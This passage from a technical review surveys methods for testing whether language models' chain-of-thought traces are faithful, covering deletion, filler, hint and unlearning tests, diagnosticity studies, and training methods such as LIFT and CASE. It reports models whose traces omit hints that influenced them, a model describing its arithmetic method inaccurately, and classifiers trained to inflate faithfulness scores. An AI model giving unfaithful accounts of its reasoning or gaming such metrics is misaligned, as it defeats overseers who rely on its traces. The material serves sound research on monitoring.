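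Deleting the trace would not have revealed this difference. When the trace and the evidence agreed, removing the trace lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 6.6 points in the first arrangement and 3.7 in the second. A deletion test measures how much a trace helps, and a trace can help a model equally in two arrangements even if the model follows the trace's errors much more often in one.

### Removing the answer and testing every position

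To find out whether a model uses the reasoning in a finished trace, the tester should delete the answer statement from both the original and the corrupted versions, and use the stripped original as the baseline. The tester could instead keep the same answer statement in every version, so that the corruption can't alter it. But if that answer is correct, the model can copy it and the corrupted reasoning will look harmless, as in Garcia's second experiment. A tester who keeps the statement should therefore run the test once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one.

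The answer may also appear before the last line. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, observed that a step stating a conclusion strongly influences the final answer and, when it comes mid-trace, also influences later reasoning. With Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, such steps were more frequent when the model was confident before it reasoned. Using only traces without an answer statement would therefore bias the sample towards questions the model was unsure about, so it is better to strip the statement from all traces.

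Sometimes the tester cannot cleanly separate the answer from the reasoning. If the tester deletes the last sentence of the television trace, the sentence before it still gives 7.2%, which identifies option D. Also deleting that number removes the result of the multiplication, which is part of the reasoning. The tester can run both versions and report how much the score changes.

Any text that replaces the answer line needs to be checked for its own effect on the model's answers. Garcia first used "Therefore. Let me verify this computation", and Qwen 2.5-7B then gave the negative of the correct number in 94 of 100 problems. With a more neutral sentence, the model still solved only 27.3% of the problems, compared with 60.6% when it had the answer line. On the 76 problems that it solved in both formats, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the answer line and 10.5 points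 without it. Those problems are a selected group, but accuracy before corruption is the same in both formats.

The tester should also corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately and report all three results. Garcia recommends this, along with a question-only control and a record of where the answer appears. In Qwen 2.5-3B, testing only the first third would have found no effect and missed the large effect of corrupting the last third.

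Early answering needs a smaller change. The tester can treat the trace as ending just before the answer sentence, and compare the answer the model gives at each earlier cutoff with the one it gives there. In mistake insertion with regeneration, the new answer line can stay because the model writes it, but the tester should separately score mistakes inserted into the original answer sentence.

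## What the model would have answered without the trace

When a model gives the same answer with and without its trace, the trace may have had no influence, or the question may have been easy enough to answer without reasoning. When the tester keeps none of the trace, early answering measures the share of answers that differ, or change rate. This rate depends heavily on what the model can do without reasoning, so raw rates are a poor basis for comparing tasks or models.

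### How accuracy limits the score

Let a be the model's accuracy without a trace and b its accuracy with one. Both answers are correct on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, and on those questions they agree. Therefore:

change rate ≤ 2 − a − b

The model that Lanham and colleagues tested was 96% accurate on ARC Easy both with and without a trace, so the trace could have changed at most 8% of its answers, even if the model had taken every answer from it. On AQuA, where accuracy was 28% without a trace and 43% with one, the same calculation sets no limit. High accuracy doesn't fully explain the low rate on OpenBookQA, where the trace could have changed up to 34% of the answers but changed fewer than 10%.

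The older scores had similar limits. Edin and colleagues built toy models that show this. In the model with redundant features, comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.60 under any feature ranking. In another, which needs both features in each of two pairs, it is 0.65 even with the worst possible ranking.

DeYoung and colleagues reported a random baseline for this reason, and Carton and colleagues rescaled their scores by the model's output on an empty input. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) used the same rescaling, with a sequence of zeros as the empty input. Rescaling can change the conclusions. In Carton and colleagues' raw results for FEVER, rationales for "refutes" were more comprehensive than those for "supports". This difference largely disappeared after rescaling, so it probably came from the model's default answer. A similar difference between negative and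 positive film reviews remained after rescaling.

### Model size and addition problems

Lanham and colleagues used the change rate to study how reliance on the trace varies with model size. They expected larger models to rely on it less, because a larger model is more likely to get the answer without it. They tested a series of models with up to 175 billion parameters on their eight tasks. They chose the change rate because running every test on every model would have taken too much computation, and because it had predicted the results of early answering and mistake insertion well.

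On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On every task except AQuA and LogiQA, it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models did. Those smaller models gained little or no accuracy from their traces, and the researchers suspect these models couldn't yet use them.

They also set addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, to control the difficulty directly. The models had to write out the total instead of choosing an option. The trace changed fewer answers for larger models and, at any given size, on easier sums. The answers with and without the trace are unlikely to match by chance, because a model that can't add sixteen numbers without a trace will seldom produce the same wrong total twice.

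Lanham and colleagues conclude that only models within a certain range of ability on a task seem to produce faithful traces. They suggest that people who need faithful explanations may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

### Two models that use their traces alike

One model can have a lower change rate than another even if both use their traces in the same way. Suppose a strong and a weak model each answer 100 questions with four options, every trace reaches the correct answer, and both models always give the answer that their trace reaches. Without a trace, the strong model can answer 90 of the questions correctly and the weak one 40, and both guess at the rest.

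The strong model gives the same answer with and without the trace on the 90 questions it knows and on about 2.5 of the 10 where it guesses, so its change rate is 7.5%. The weak model gives the same answer on the 40 questions it knows and on about 15 of the 60 where it guesses, so its change rate is 45%. The weak model appears six times as faithful, although both models always follow their traces.

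If the tester counts only the questions that each model couldn't answer without a trace, the rates are 7.5 out of 10 and 45 out of 60, or 75% for both. The remaining 25% are lucky guesses. Choosing the weak model would only increase the share of questions for which the model needs a trace, without giving the user traces that describe the model's reasoning any better.

### Correcting for a favourite letter

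Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment with three families of openly available models: Llama 2 in three sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, Pythia DPO in six sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion, and FLAN-T5 together with the larger FLAN-UL2. They report the share of answers that stay the same without the trace, which they call "unfaithfulness".

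Pythia's results were most faithful at an intermediate size, which appeared to match the earlier pattern, but its smallest model chose the same letter nearly every time. That model gave the same answer with and without a trace on at least 98% of questions in seven of the eight tasks, and it performed at about chance on most of them. On TruthfulQA, where the dataset always lists the correct answer as option A, it scored 100% without a trace, but only 26% when the experimenters shuffled the options.

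To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues ask each question twice without a trace, the second time with the options in a random order. Let N be the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter both times. Then:

normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that are the same with and without the trace) / N

A model that always picks A has an N of 1, so 99% agreement gives a score of 0.99. The strong and weak models in the earlier example have no favourite letter, so with four options their N is about 0.25. Their scores are 0.925/0.25 = 3.7 and 0.55/0.25 = 2.2, so the score can exceed 1. Dividing by N corrects for a favourite letter but not for ability, so the strong model still looks less faithful than the weak one, by the same ratio as before.

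Bentham and colleagues found that the raw score had almost no linear relation to accuracy across models and tasks, with an R² of 0.025. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other explains.) After the correction, R² was 0.74. The raw relation was weak because agreement was high both among weak models that tended to pick the same letter and among strong models that could answer correctly without the trace.

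Part of the stronger relation may come from the formula. When the options move, a model that knows the answer changes its letter, which lowers N and raises its score. But the researchers also tried a method without the division. They gave the model the options in one order when it answered directly and in another when it wrote a trace, and checked whether it chose the same option. R² was then even higher, at 0.862. These are the results for ARC Challenge:

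| Model | Accuracy with trace (%) | Same answer, options in one order (%) | Same answer, options in two orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 24.0 | 99.6 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.4 | 66.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.0 | 70.9 | 62.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.6 | 76.4 | 75.2 |

Reordering lowers Pythia's agreement to the level of chance but hardly affects the largest Llama model. The values in the last column are close to each model's accuracy. Bentham and colleagues still prefer the ratio, because the second method changes the order and adds the trace at the same time.

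The decline in faithfulness among larger Llama 2 models remains after the correction. Bentham and colleagues take this as support for the view that models above a certain ability rely less on their traces. But the pattern varies by task. Between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, uncorrected agreement rose on five of the eight tasks and fell on AQuA, MMLU and TruthfulQA. On AQuA it fell from 45.7% to 39.4%, and traces raised the largest model's accuracy by more than nine points, so that model probably relied on them more than the smallest did.

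The turning point at 13 billion parameters does not generalise. For Llama 2, the decline seems to begin below 7 billion. Pythia's turning point was at one billion before the correction made the curve much flatter. On the addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answers most often with both two-digit and three-digit numbers, but with only three model sizes, a small shift would be hard to see.

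The paper cites Recursive ROAR only when reviewing earlier faithfulness tests, and its own experiments involve no retraining. Its correction is closer to Carton and colleagues' rescaling, since both measure what the model tends to answer regardless of the evidence.

Bentham and colleagues conclude that the change rate is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, and they reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful traces. The correlation between the corrected score and accuracy shows that the score provides little information beyond accuracy, which is much easier to measure. The correlation alone doesn't prove Bentham and colleagues right, because Lanham and colleagues had predicted that more capable models would rely less on their traces.

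### The question-only control as a precondition

*The Last Word Often Wins* requires a question-only control before a corruption test can be interpreted. Accuracy must exceed the control's by a set minimum, and a statistical test must rule out chance as the explanation.

Garcia introduced the rule after finding that models could answer many problems in an easy arithmetic set without any reasoning. On his 60 harder artificial problems, Phi-3-mini scored 80% with a worked solution and 23.3% without one, so it clearly met the requirement. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 18.3% with a worked solution and 8.3% without one. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), so he treats this model's results on those problems as descriptive only.

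The requirement matters most when corrupting the trace doesn't change the answer. If the answer does change, the corrupted text evidently influenced the model, whether or not the model could have answered without the trace.

Average accuracy is too crude for this purpose, however. On LogiQA, traces changed many answers but barely raised accuracy, so the dataset might well fail Garcia's requirement. The tester should therefore also compare the model's answers to each question with and without the trace.

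A tester can ask each question several times without a trace, with the options in different orders, to separate the questions the model reliably answers correctly from the rest. Answer-change rates on the rest are easier to compare between models, although a strong model's remaining questions will usually be harder than a weak model's. For the questions the model can answer without a trace, the tester can insert a mistake in the trace and see whether the model follows it.

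### The same deletion in eight models

Accuracy isn't the only thing that makes models differ. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested eight reasoning models on tasks that take several turns and require calls to software tools. In one condition, the models kept the reasoning they had written in earlier turns. In another, the experimenters deleted that reasoning but left the earlier actions, their results and the current turn's reasoning. They ran each condition with three random seeds, and an automatic checker decided whether the model had completed the task. These are the results for five of the models:

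| Model | Success, old reasoning kept (%) | Success, old reasoning deleted (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 | 51.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 | 16.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 | −0.2 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 | −3.9 |

Three of these models have 32 billion parameters, but their losses range from −0.2 to 51.3 points. Li and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to deletion depends on the particular model version, so testers have to measure it rather than infer it from size. They limit the claim to a fixed set of tasks and a fixed method of scoring.

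The raw losses are again hard to compare because the models started with different success rates. Baichuan-M2-32B lost 51.3 points and GLM-Z1-9B lost 16.5, but the losses were closer as shares of their original success, at 99% and 86%. R1-Distill-14B succeeded so rarely that it had less than one point to lose. The losses also varied by task type. Baichuan-M2-32B lost 64.7 points on the basic tasks but only 7.8 on tasks where a necessary tool was missing, probably because it seldom succeeded on the latter to begin with.

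Old reasoning may have been useful even if deleting it barely lowers the success rate. In one session, Qwen3-8B completed the task with 6 tool calls when it had its old reasoning and with 410 when it didn't. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model working out the deleted steps again. Qwen3-32B's success rate varied by only 3.5 points whether they deleted none, some or all of its old reasoning. They leave open whether that model rebuilt the missing steps or had never needed them.

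Training may explain some of the differences between models, though the experiment doesn't test this. If a model's training rarely included reasoning from earlier turns, deleting that reasoning would match the conditions it was trained in. The study also differs from early answering because the model could still reason in the current turn, and the score measured success on the task rather than a change of answer. The results support the claim that models differ in how they use earlier reasoning more strongly than the claim that any one trace was faithful.

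### Forecasts made before the reasoning

So far, low change rates have mostly occurred alongside high accuracy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found a low change rate on a task that is hard for the model. They tested Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which was trained to predict news events from articles in its prompt. They ran each question ten times with normal reasoning and ten times with an empty reasoning section followed by a forced answer.

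The model's answer without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets drawn from a different news source. The answers were short free text, so a preference for one multiple-choice letter can't explain the agreement. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the test questions, and the model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without it.

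A fair ceiling for the 67% would be how often two separate sets of ten reasoned runs have the same most common answer, because reasoned answers also disagree with one another. For the smaller model in the same family, the most common answer accounted for 66% of the reasoned answers at the lowest level of randomness and about 30% at a much higher one. Using the most common of ten answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

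On about two thirds of the questions, the trace increased the probability of the model's leading answer. But when the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and ended with the same wrong answer in 72%. Sarfati and colleagues explain that in such cases the correct answer was usually not among the model's candidates. An unchanged answer can therefore also mean that the model lacked the necessary information, which more reasoning would not supply.

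### Decoration or an unneeded trace

A low score has two main explanations. The model may write the trace without using it, or it may be that the model would use a trace if it needed one, but this task didn't require it. The change rate alone can't show which is correct.

The results on addition problems favour the second reading for the models that Lanham and colleagues tested. The same model changed its answer more often as the sums became harder, which would be surprising if its traces never affected its answers. In the worked example, the strong model scored 7.5% while taking every answer from its trace, so the first reading can be badly wrong.

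Bentham and colleagues suggest a further possibility, that a capable model stores the trace's information in its parameters and can use it without writing it down. The trace might then describe the reasoning correctly even though deleting it doesn't change the answer. They propose testing this by finding the parameters that store each step's information and altering them. If the trace is faithful, this should harm the answer more than altering random parameters.

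The forecasting study contains some evidence for decoration. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than five points, and in 107 of those (23%) the trace changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. The comparison relied on overlapping words and characters, so it could have missed a small but important change. Still, question difficulty can't explain this result, because removing the article changed the forecast without a detectable change in the trace.

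Under either reading, if the model would have given a particular answer anyway, the trace is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. But the readings imply different results on harder questions. If the model never uses its trace, the trace will be no more informative there, whereas a model that ignores its trace only on easy questions should start to depend on it. A tester can distinguish the two by raising the difficulty within one type of task and checking whether the change rate and the gain in accuracy rise together.

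## Checking the tests against known cases and against each other

Removal tests of both rationales and reasoning traces are hard to check because nobody has a true account of the model's reasoning to compare the scores with. Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on an invented token, so they knew one clue the classifiers used, but nobody can plant a large model's whole reasoning in the same way. Researchers instead build pairs of explanations in which one is probably more faithful, compare several tests on the same explanation, or alter the model rather than the text.

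### Telling an explanation from random weights

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared four explanations of how a classifier judged one sentence from a film review. LIME's explanation came last for sufficiency, but first on a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must go before the label flips. To decide which metric to trust, they defined diagnosticity, the probability that a metric F prefers the more faithful of two explanations u and v:

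D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating this requires pairs where the better explanation is known. Chan and colleagues gave every word a random weight to produce v, and used LIME, gradients, integrated gradients or word omission (deleting one word at a time) to produce u. They argue that u is very likely to be more faithful because these methods at least consult the model. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN). These are the averages for five of their six metrics:

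| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, CNN (%) | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (whether probability rises as more important words are added) | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the label flips | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

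Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and need few runs. The 8.1% in the last row is low because the formula counts ties as failures, not because random weights usually score better. Deleting one word seldom flips a label, so both explanations usually score 0. Testers should therefore report wins, ties and losses separately.

The pairs are also biased towards comprehensiveness. Word omission ranks words by how far the probability falls when each one is deleted, and comprehensiveness scores a ranking by how far the probability falls when its top words are deleted. The assumption that u is better may also be wrong. Hooker and colleagues found that gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random on images after retraining. Chan and colleagues prove that if each pair has a probability below ε of being the wrong way round, the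 estimate is off by less than ε. With an ε of 0.05, the error could be larger than the three-point gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for BERT.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports much lower average diagnosticity, at 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. "Soft" versions, which remove or keep part of each word's numerical representation in proportion to its importance, reached 0.529 and 0.462. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Chan and colleagues, because the datasets only partly overlap and the scores are normalised, but a tester still can't assume that comprehensiveness will pick the better explanation three times out of four.

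Beating random weights is also a low standard. Most users want to choose between two plausible explanations, and a metric could reject random ones every time and still not help with that choice.

### Editing what the model knows

Random weights have no obvious counterpart for written reasoning, since random text isn't an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead make two altered versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version gives Berlin as the capital of France, and the other gives London. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good test should rate this explanation above one that names London when applied to the first version.

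In the main experiments, they changed the model's beliefs by putting the new fact in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. The tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects in a category, and answering questions that take several steps. They adapted the tests of Lanham and colleagues to measure changes in the answer's score. These are the diagnosticity results for three of the tasks, where 0.50 is the random baseline:

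| Test | Facts, Qwen2.5-7B | Facts, Gemma 2 9B | Counting, Qwen2.5-7B | Counting, Gemma 2 9B | Several steps, Qwen2.5-7B | Several steps, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Mistake insertion | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

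No test reliably beat chance on the multi-step questions, the task most like ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The filler test was the best of the four for Qwen on fact-checking and the worst for Gemma. Paraphrasing beat the baseline significantly in five of eight combinations of model and task, more often than any other test, but never by much.

The ranking isn't settled. These results come from the February 2025 version of the study. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites the later conference version for the claim that the filler and early-answering tests are among the most reliable.

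When a test records only whether the answer changed, ties ruin the score, as they did for Chan and colleagues. With Qwen on fact-checking, switching to this kind of scoring lowered the filler test's score from 0.824 to 0.008. Zaman and Srivastava recommend continuous scores, which help here by breaking ties.

The low scores may also arise because these tests don't measure what the pairs vary. In the filler test, let p(no | u) be the probability of the answer "no" after the faithful explanation, p(no | v) the probability after the unfaithful one, and p(no | dots) the probability after filler. If both explanations are replaced by the same dots, the difference between their scores is:

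[p(no | u) − p(no | dots)] − [p(no | v) − p(no | dots)] = p(no | u) − p(no | v)

The filler cancels out, so whichever explanation makes "no" more likely gets the higher score. The Berlin explanation repeats what is already in the prompt, while the London one adds another reason to reject Paris, so a model could be more confident in "no" after the unfaithful explanation. Low diagnosticity is good evidence that the filler test doesn't identify which explanation describes the model's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence against using the test to measure reliance on a trace.

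The method also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did so in the fact-checking task, but they did so less than half the time in the analogy task, which makes the analogy scores hard to use. The likely reason is that the analogy edits contradicted well-known facts about capitals.

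They repeated the experiments with a method that edits the model's weights, and concluded from correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 that the choice of editing method makes little difference. But on fact-checking, the correlation of 0.91 depends on two tests that scored almost zero under both methods, and without them it is about −0.4. The filler test's score fell from 0.824 to 0.459 when they edited the weights, so its success with Qwen seems to depend on having the new fact in the prompt.

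### Why tests disagree

Two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even if neither contains an error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove this for each pair of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the word weights predict and the actual change.

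Comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a classifier adds 0.5 to its score for one word and 0.4 for another. One explanation gives these words weights of 5 and 4, and another gives them 0.44 and 0.46. The first does better on comprehensiveness because it ranks the words correctly, so deleting its top word lowers the score by 0.5 rather than 0.4. The second does much better on infidelity because its weights are close to the true effects. If the tester deletes each word in turn, its infidelity is about 0.004, compared with 16.6 for the first.

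Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves testers some choices, which they have to justify by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. Their example is the notice a US lender must send after refusing credit, which has to list the principal reasons. They discuss only word weights and rationales, but the same argument helps with a dispute about traces.

The dispute concerns the hint test. A tester adds a hint to the prompt, for example that a Stanford professor favours option A, and looks at cases where the model switches to A. A trace that doesn't mention the hint counts as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three models with three to eight billion parameters, using three question sets and three kinds of hint. At least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful in every combination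 of model, question set and hint. A language model judged whether each trace mentioned the hint, and its judgments matched the researchers' own 80% of the time.

They then applied the filler test to the traces that had failed. In many settings, replacing the trace with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, and the figure reached 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one kind of hint. These traces influenced the answer even though they left out the hint, so they count as faithful under the filler test.

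Zaman and Srivastava describe such traces as incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't include everything that affected an answer. To support this, they sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. More samples made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in black squares marking the answer.

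However, a model can be likely to mention the hint at least once in 16 samples even if it is unlikely to mention it in any one of them. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent traces would mention it about 89% of the time, but a user who reads one trace would see no mention of it 87% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention this hint, but not that its usual traces are adequate.

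### What causal dependence leaves out

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why passing a removal test isn't enough to show that a trace is faithful. They say a faithful trace needs four properties. Causal relevance means that changing a step can change the answer. Causal dependence means that the answer follows from the stated reasoning rather than from another factor. Completeness means that the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer. Soundness means that the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or law. They call the four jointly necessary, but also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

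One example from Barez and colleagues asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the correct answer is 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies it into its last step and answers 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. Barez and colleagues present this as a failure of causal dependence, but a removal test could easily miss it. If the tester changes the 32 in the last step to 35, the model may well answer 35, because its answer depends on the written step even though the trace doesn't show why that step contained 32.

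Their other example comes from research on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues think that only access to a model's internals can reveal such shortcuts, because the text is coherent. They also think a trace with this fault can still be useful once someone has validated it, because it is incomplete rather than false. But if Haiku didn't carry the one, its description was false.

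The disagreement with Zaman and Srivastava is partly about terminology. Both sides accept that a trace needn't report every internal computation. But Barez and colleagues define a trace that omits a decisive hint as unfaithful, while Zaman and Srivastava allow that it may only be incomplete. Either way, an overseer looking for signs that a model follows improper hints needs the trace to mention them. The filler test can't help with that, though it does help determine whether the text influenced the answer.

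Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% treat the trace as an account of the model's reasoning and rely on it for their method or safety claim. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

### A necessity measure that ranked two models the wrong way

Hints can also be used to check other tests, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* does for several automatic measures on Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed a model's answer, four language models judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Qwen acknowledged it in 89.4% of these cases and the distilled model in 54.3%, so the paper treats Qwen as the more faithful model.

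One measure of necessity compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace:

KL-Nec = D_KL[p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)]

Here P is the prompt, C the trace and A the answer. The researchers block the answer's access to the trace, and a larger value should mean that the model depends more on its trace. The measure differed significantly between the two models, but it was higher for the distilled model, contrary to the ranking by acknowledged hints. A gradient-based measure gave the expected order. It calculates the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the trace's tokens as a share of its total sensitivity. The uncertainty of an outside model predicting the answer from the trace alone also gave the expected order.

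KL-Nec is a finer version of the question-only control, so it probably has the same problem with answers that the model would have given anyway. In this experiment the hint is in the prompt, and if Qwen can take the suggested answer directly from there, blocking the trace will change little, even though the trace acknowledges the hint.

However, the experiment only weakly validates the other measures. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them as expected. The expected ranking is also based on whether the models acknowledge hints, a criterion that Zaman and Srivastava dispute. A model could acknowledge a hint without needing its trace, so KL-Nec might even be measuring necessity correctly in this case.

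### Removing a step from the weights

Tutek and colleagues (2025) alter the model instead of the trace. According to Zaman and Srivastava, the method trains the model to unlearn one reasoning step and penalises changes to its behaviour elsewhere. The tester then asks the model the question again without a trace. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful. A trace counts as faithful if it has at least one faithful step.

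This is close to the test of stored knowledge that Bentham and colleagues proposed for capable models. If a model already knows that Mozart died at 35, deleting that sentence from its trace may have no effect, but making the model forget the fact should have one. The method also adds no unfamiliar text to the prompt.

Zaman and Srivastava applied it to the traces that had failed the hint test. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces they could test had a faithful step, for every question set and hint. The share was lower for Gemma 3 4B, although its traces did better on the filler test. They take this as evidence that no single metric captures faithfulness.

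The unlearning test and the filler test mostly apply to different traces. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, while the filler test passes a trace only when removing it changes the answer. So a trace that passes one test will seldom be eligible for the other, and the tests can give opposite results for a model without conflicting on any particular trace. Together, they cover more cases than either does alone.

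The rule that one faithful step is enough also makes long traces more likely to pass. Suppose unlearning any sentence has a 10% chance of changing the answer through accidental damage to the model. A trace of eight irrelevant steps would then pass 57% of the time. A tester can find out how much of the result is accidental by unlearning unrelated sentences of similar length and counting how often the answer changes.

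### The objection that the tests measure self-consistency

According to Zaman and Srivastava, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object that tests of written explanations only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't examine its inner workings. Two models that compute their answers differently could still respond identically to every edit, and a test based on outputs would then give their explanations the same score.

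Their alternative, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. The more closely the two sets match, the higher the score. Comparing contributions instead of answers didn't make the test reliable in the experiments with edited knowledge. CC-SHAP was the best test of traces for Gemma on fact-checking, but only at 0.598. On analogies it scored 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen, though the edits often failed on that task.

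The objection is strongest against tests that compare a finished explanation with the model's answers to other inputs. It is weaker against mistake insertion and truncation, because the model reads its trace when it answers. Changing the trace therefore changes part of the process that produces the answer, and a different answer shows that this part had an effect. These tests still don't show what computation the model performed on the trace, or whether that computation matches the written argument.

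Tests that use weights or gradients go further inside the model, but the objection still partly applies to them. The unlearning test changes the weights and then checks whether the answer changes, so its evidence is still an output. Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to each token, but they don't show what the model does with that token. For many purposes, such as to tell whether correcting a trace would correct the answer, the causal effect is enough. Finding out whether the model really performed a step in the trace, such as carrying the one, requires a study of its internals.

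### Training a model to score well

A score becomes less trustworthy once developers train models to raise it. Hsia and colleagues (2023) showed that they could greatly raise a classifier's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs. Their method exploited the differences between complete texts and texts with words removed.

The film-review classifier from the earlier example gave the full review a probability of 0.90. Suppose a developer trains it to recognise damaged reviews and to output 0 when the rationale is missing and 0.90 when only the rationale is left. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and sufficiency improves from 0.10 to 0, but the explanation of the original prediction is the same.

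LIFT, Swaroop and colleagues' training method, raises a score for traces in a more useful way because it changes how the model responds to its own reasoning. The training rewards the continuation that follows the irrelevant fact planted in each trace, but not the fact itself, and gives a separate weight to the correct answer.

That weight strongly affects both scores. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 0.58 for faithfulness and 90% for accuracy when trained only on answers. With the settings Swaroop and colleagues recommend, it scored 1.33 and 87%. When they removed the reward for correct answers, the faithfulness score rose to 3.14, but accuracy fell to 39%. A model that is misled by irrelevant statements can thus get a very high faithfulness score. The adversarial training of Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues had the opposite aim and would lower this score.

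One of the LIFT examples asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral. Before LIFT, Qwen3-4B explained that the music is upbeat and funerals are sombre, and every step scored zero. Afterwards it gave nearly the same argument and the same answer, but the steps averaged 3.02, so replacing one made the answer about 20 times less likely. Reading the two traces wouldn't reveal which model depended on its reasoning. LIFT may have made the trace more faithful by making the model depend on it, or it may have made the model easier to distract. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is.

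### Blocking the question

CASE combines training with a change to the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. The training data include traces that support a wrong answer, questions with misleading hints, and traces without their questions. The model learns to give the answer that the trace supports. When it answers questions after training, a mask stops the answer tokens from attending directly to the question, but they can still attend to the trace and any answer options.

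Wang and colleagues tested three models on four question sets and combined four faithfulness measures into one score. CASE had the best combined score in all 12 settings, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 37%, with about the same accuracy.

Most of the improvement on removal tests comes from the mask. On ARC Easy, replacing the trace with dots changed 4.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers before any intervention, 7.8% with the training alone, 61.0% with the mask alone and 63.6% with both. The early-answering scores rose in the same order, from 0.029 to 0.037, 0.266 and 0.281. With the mask on and the trace gone, the answer tokens can attend to little except the options and the dots, so the answer is bound to change more often. This also explains why the scores stayed high when Wang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, since they applied the mask in both.

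The mask could still be an improvement, because it blocks one way for the model to bypass its trace. But the model generates its answer from its internal values at the trace, not only from the words. It computed those values when it had access to the question, so they may contain information that the text doesn't. Brauer and colleagues showed that even dots can carry such information.

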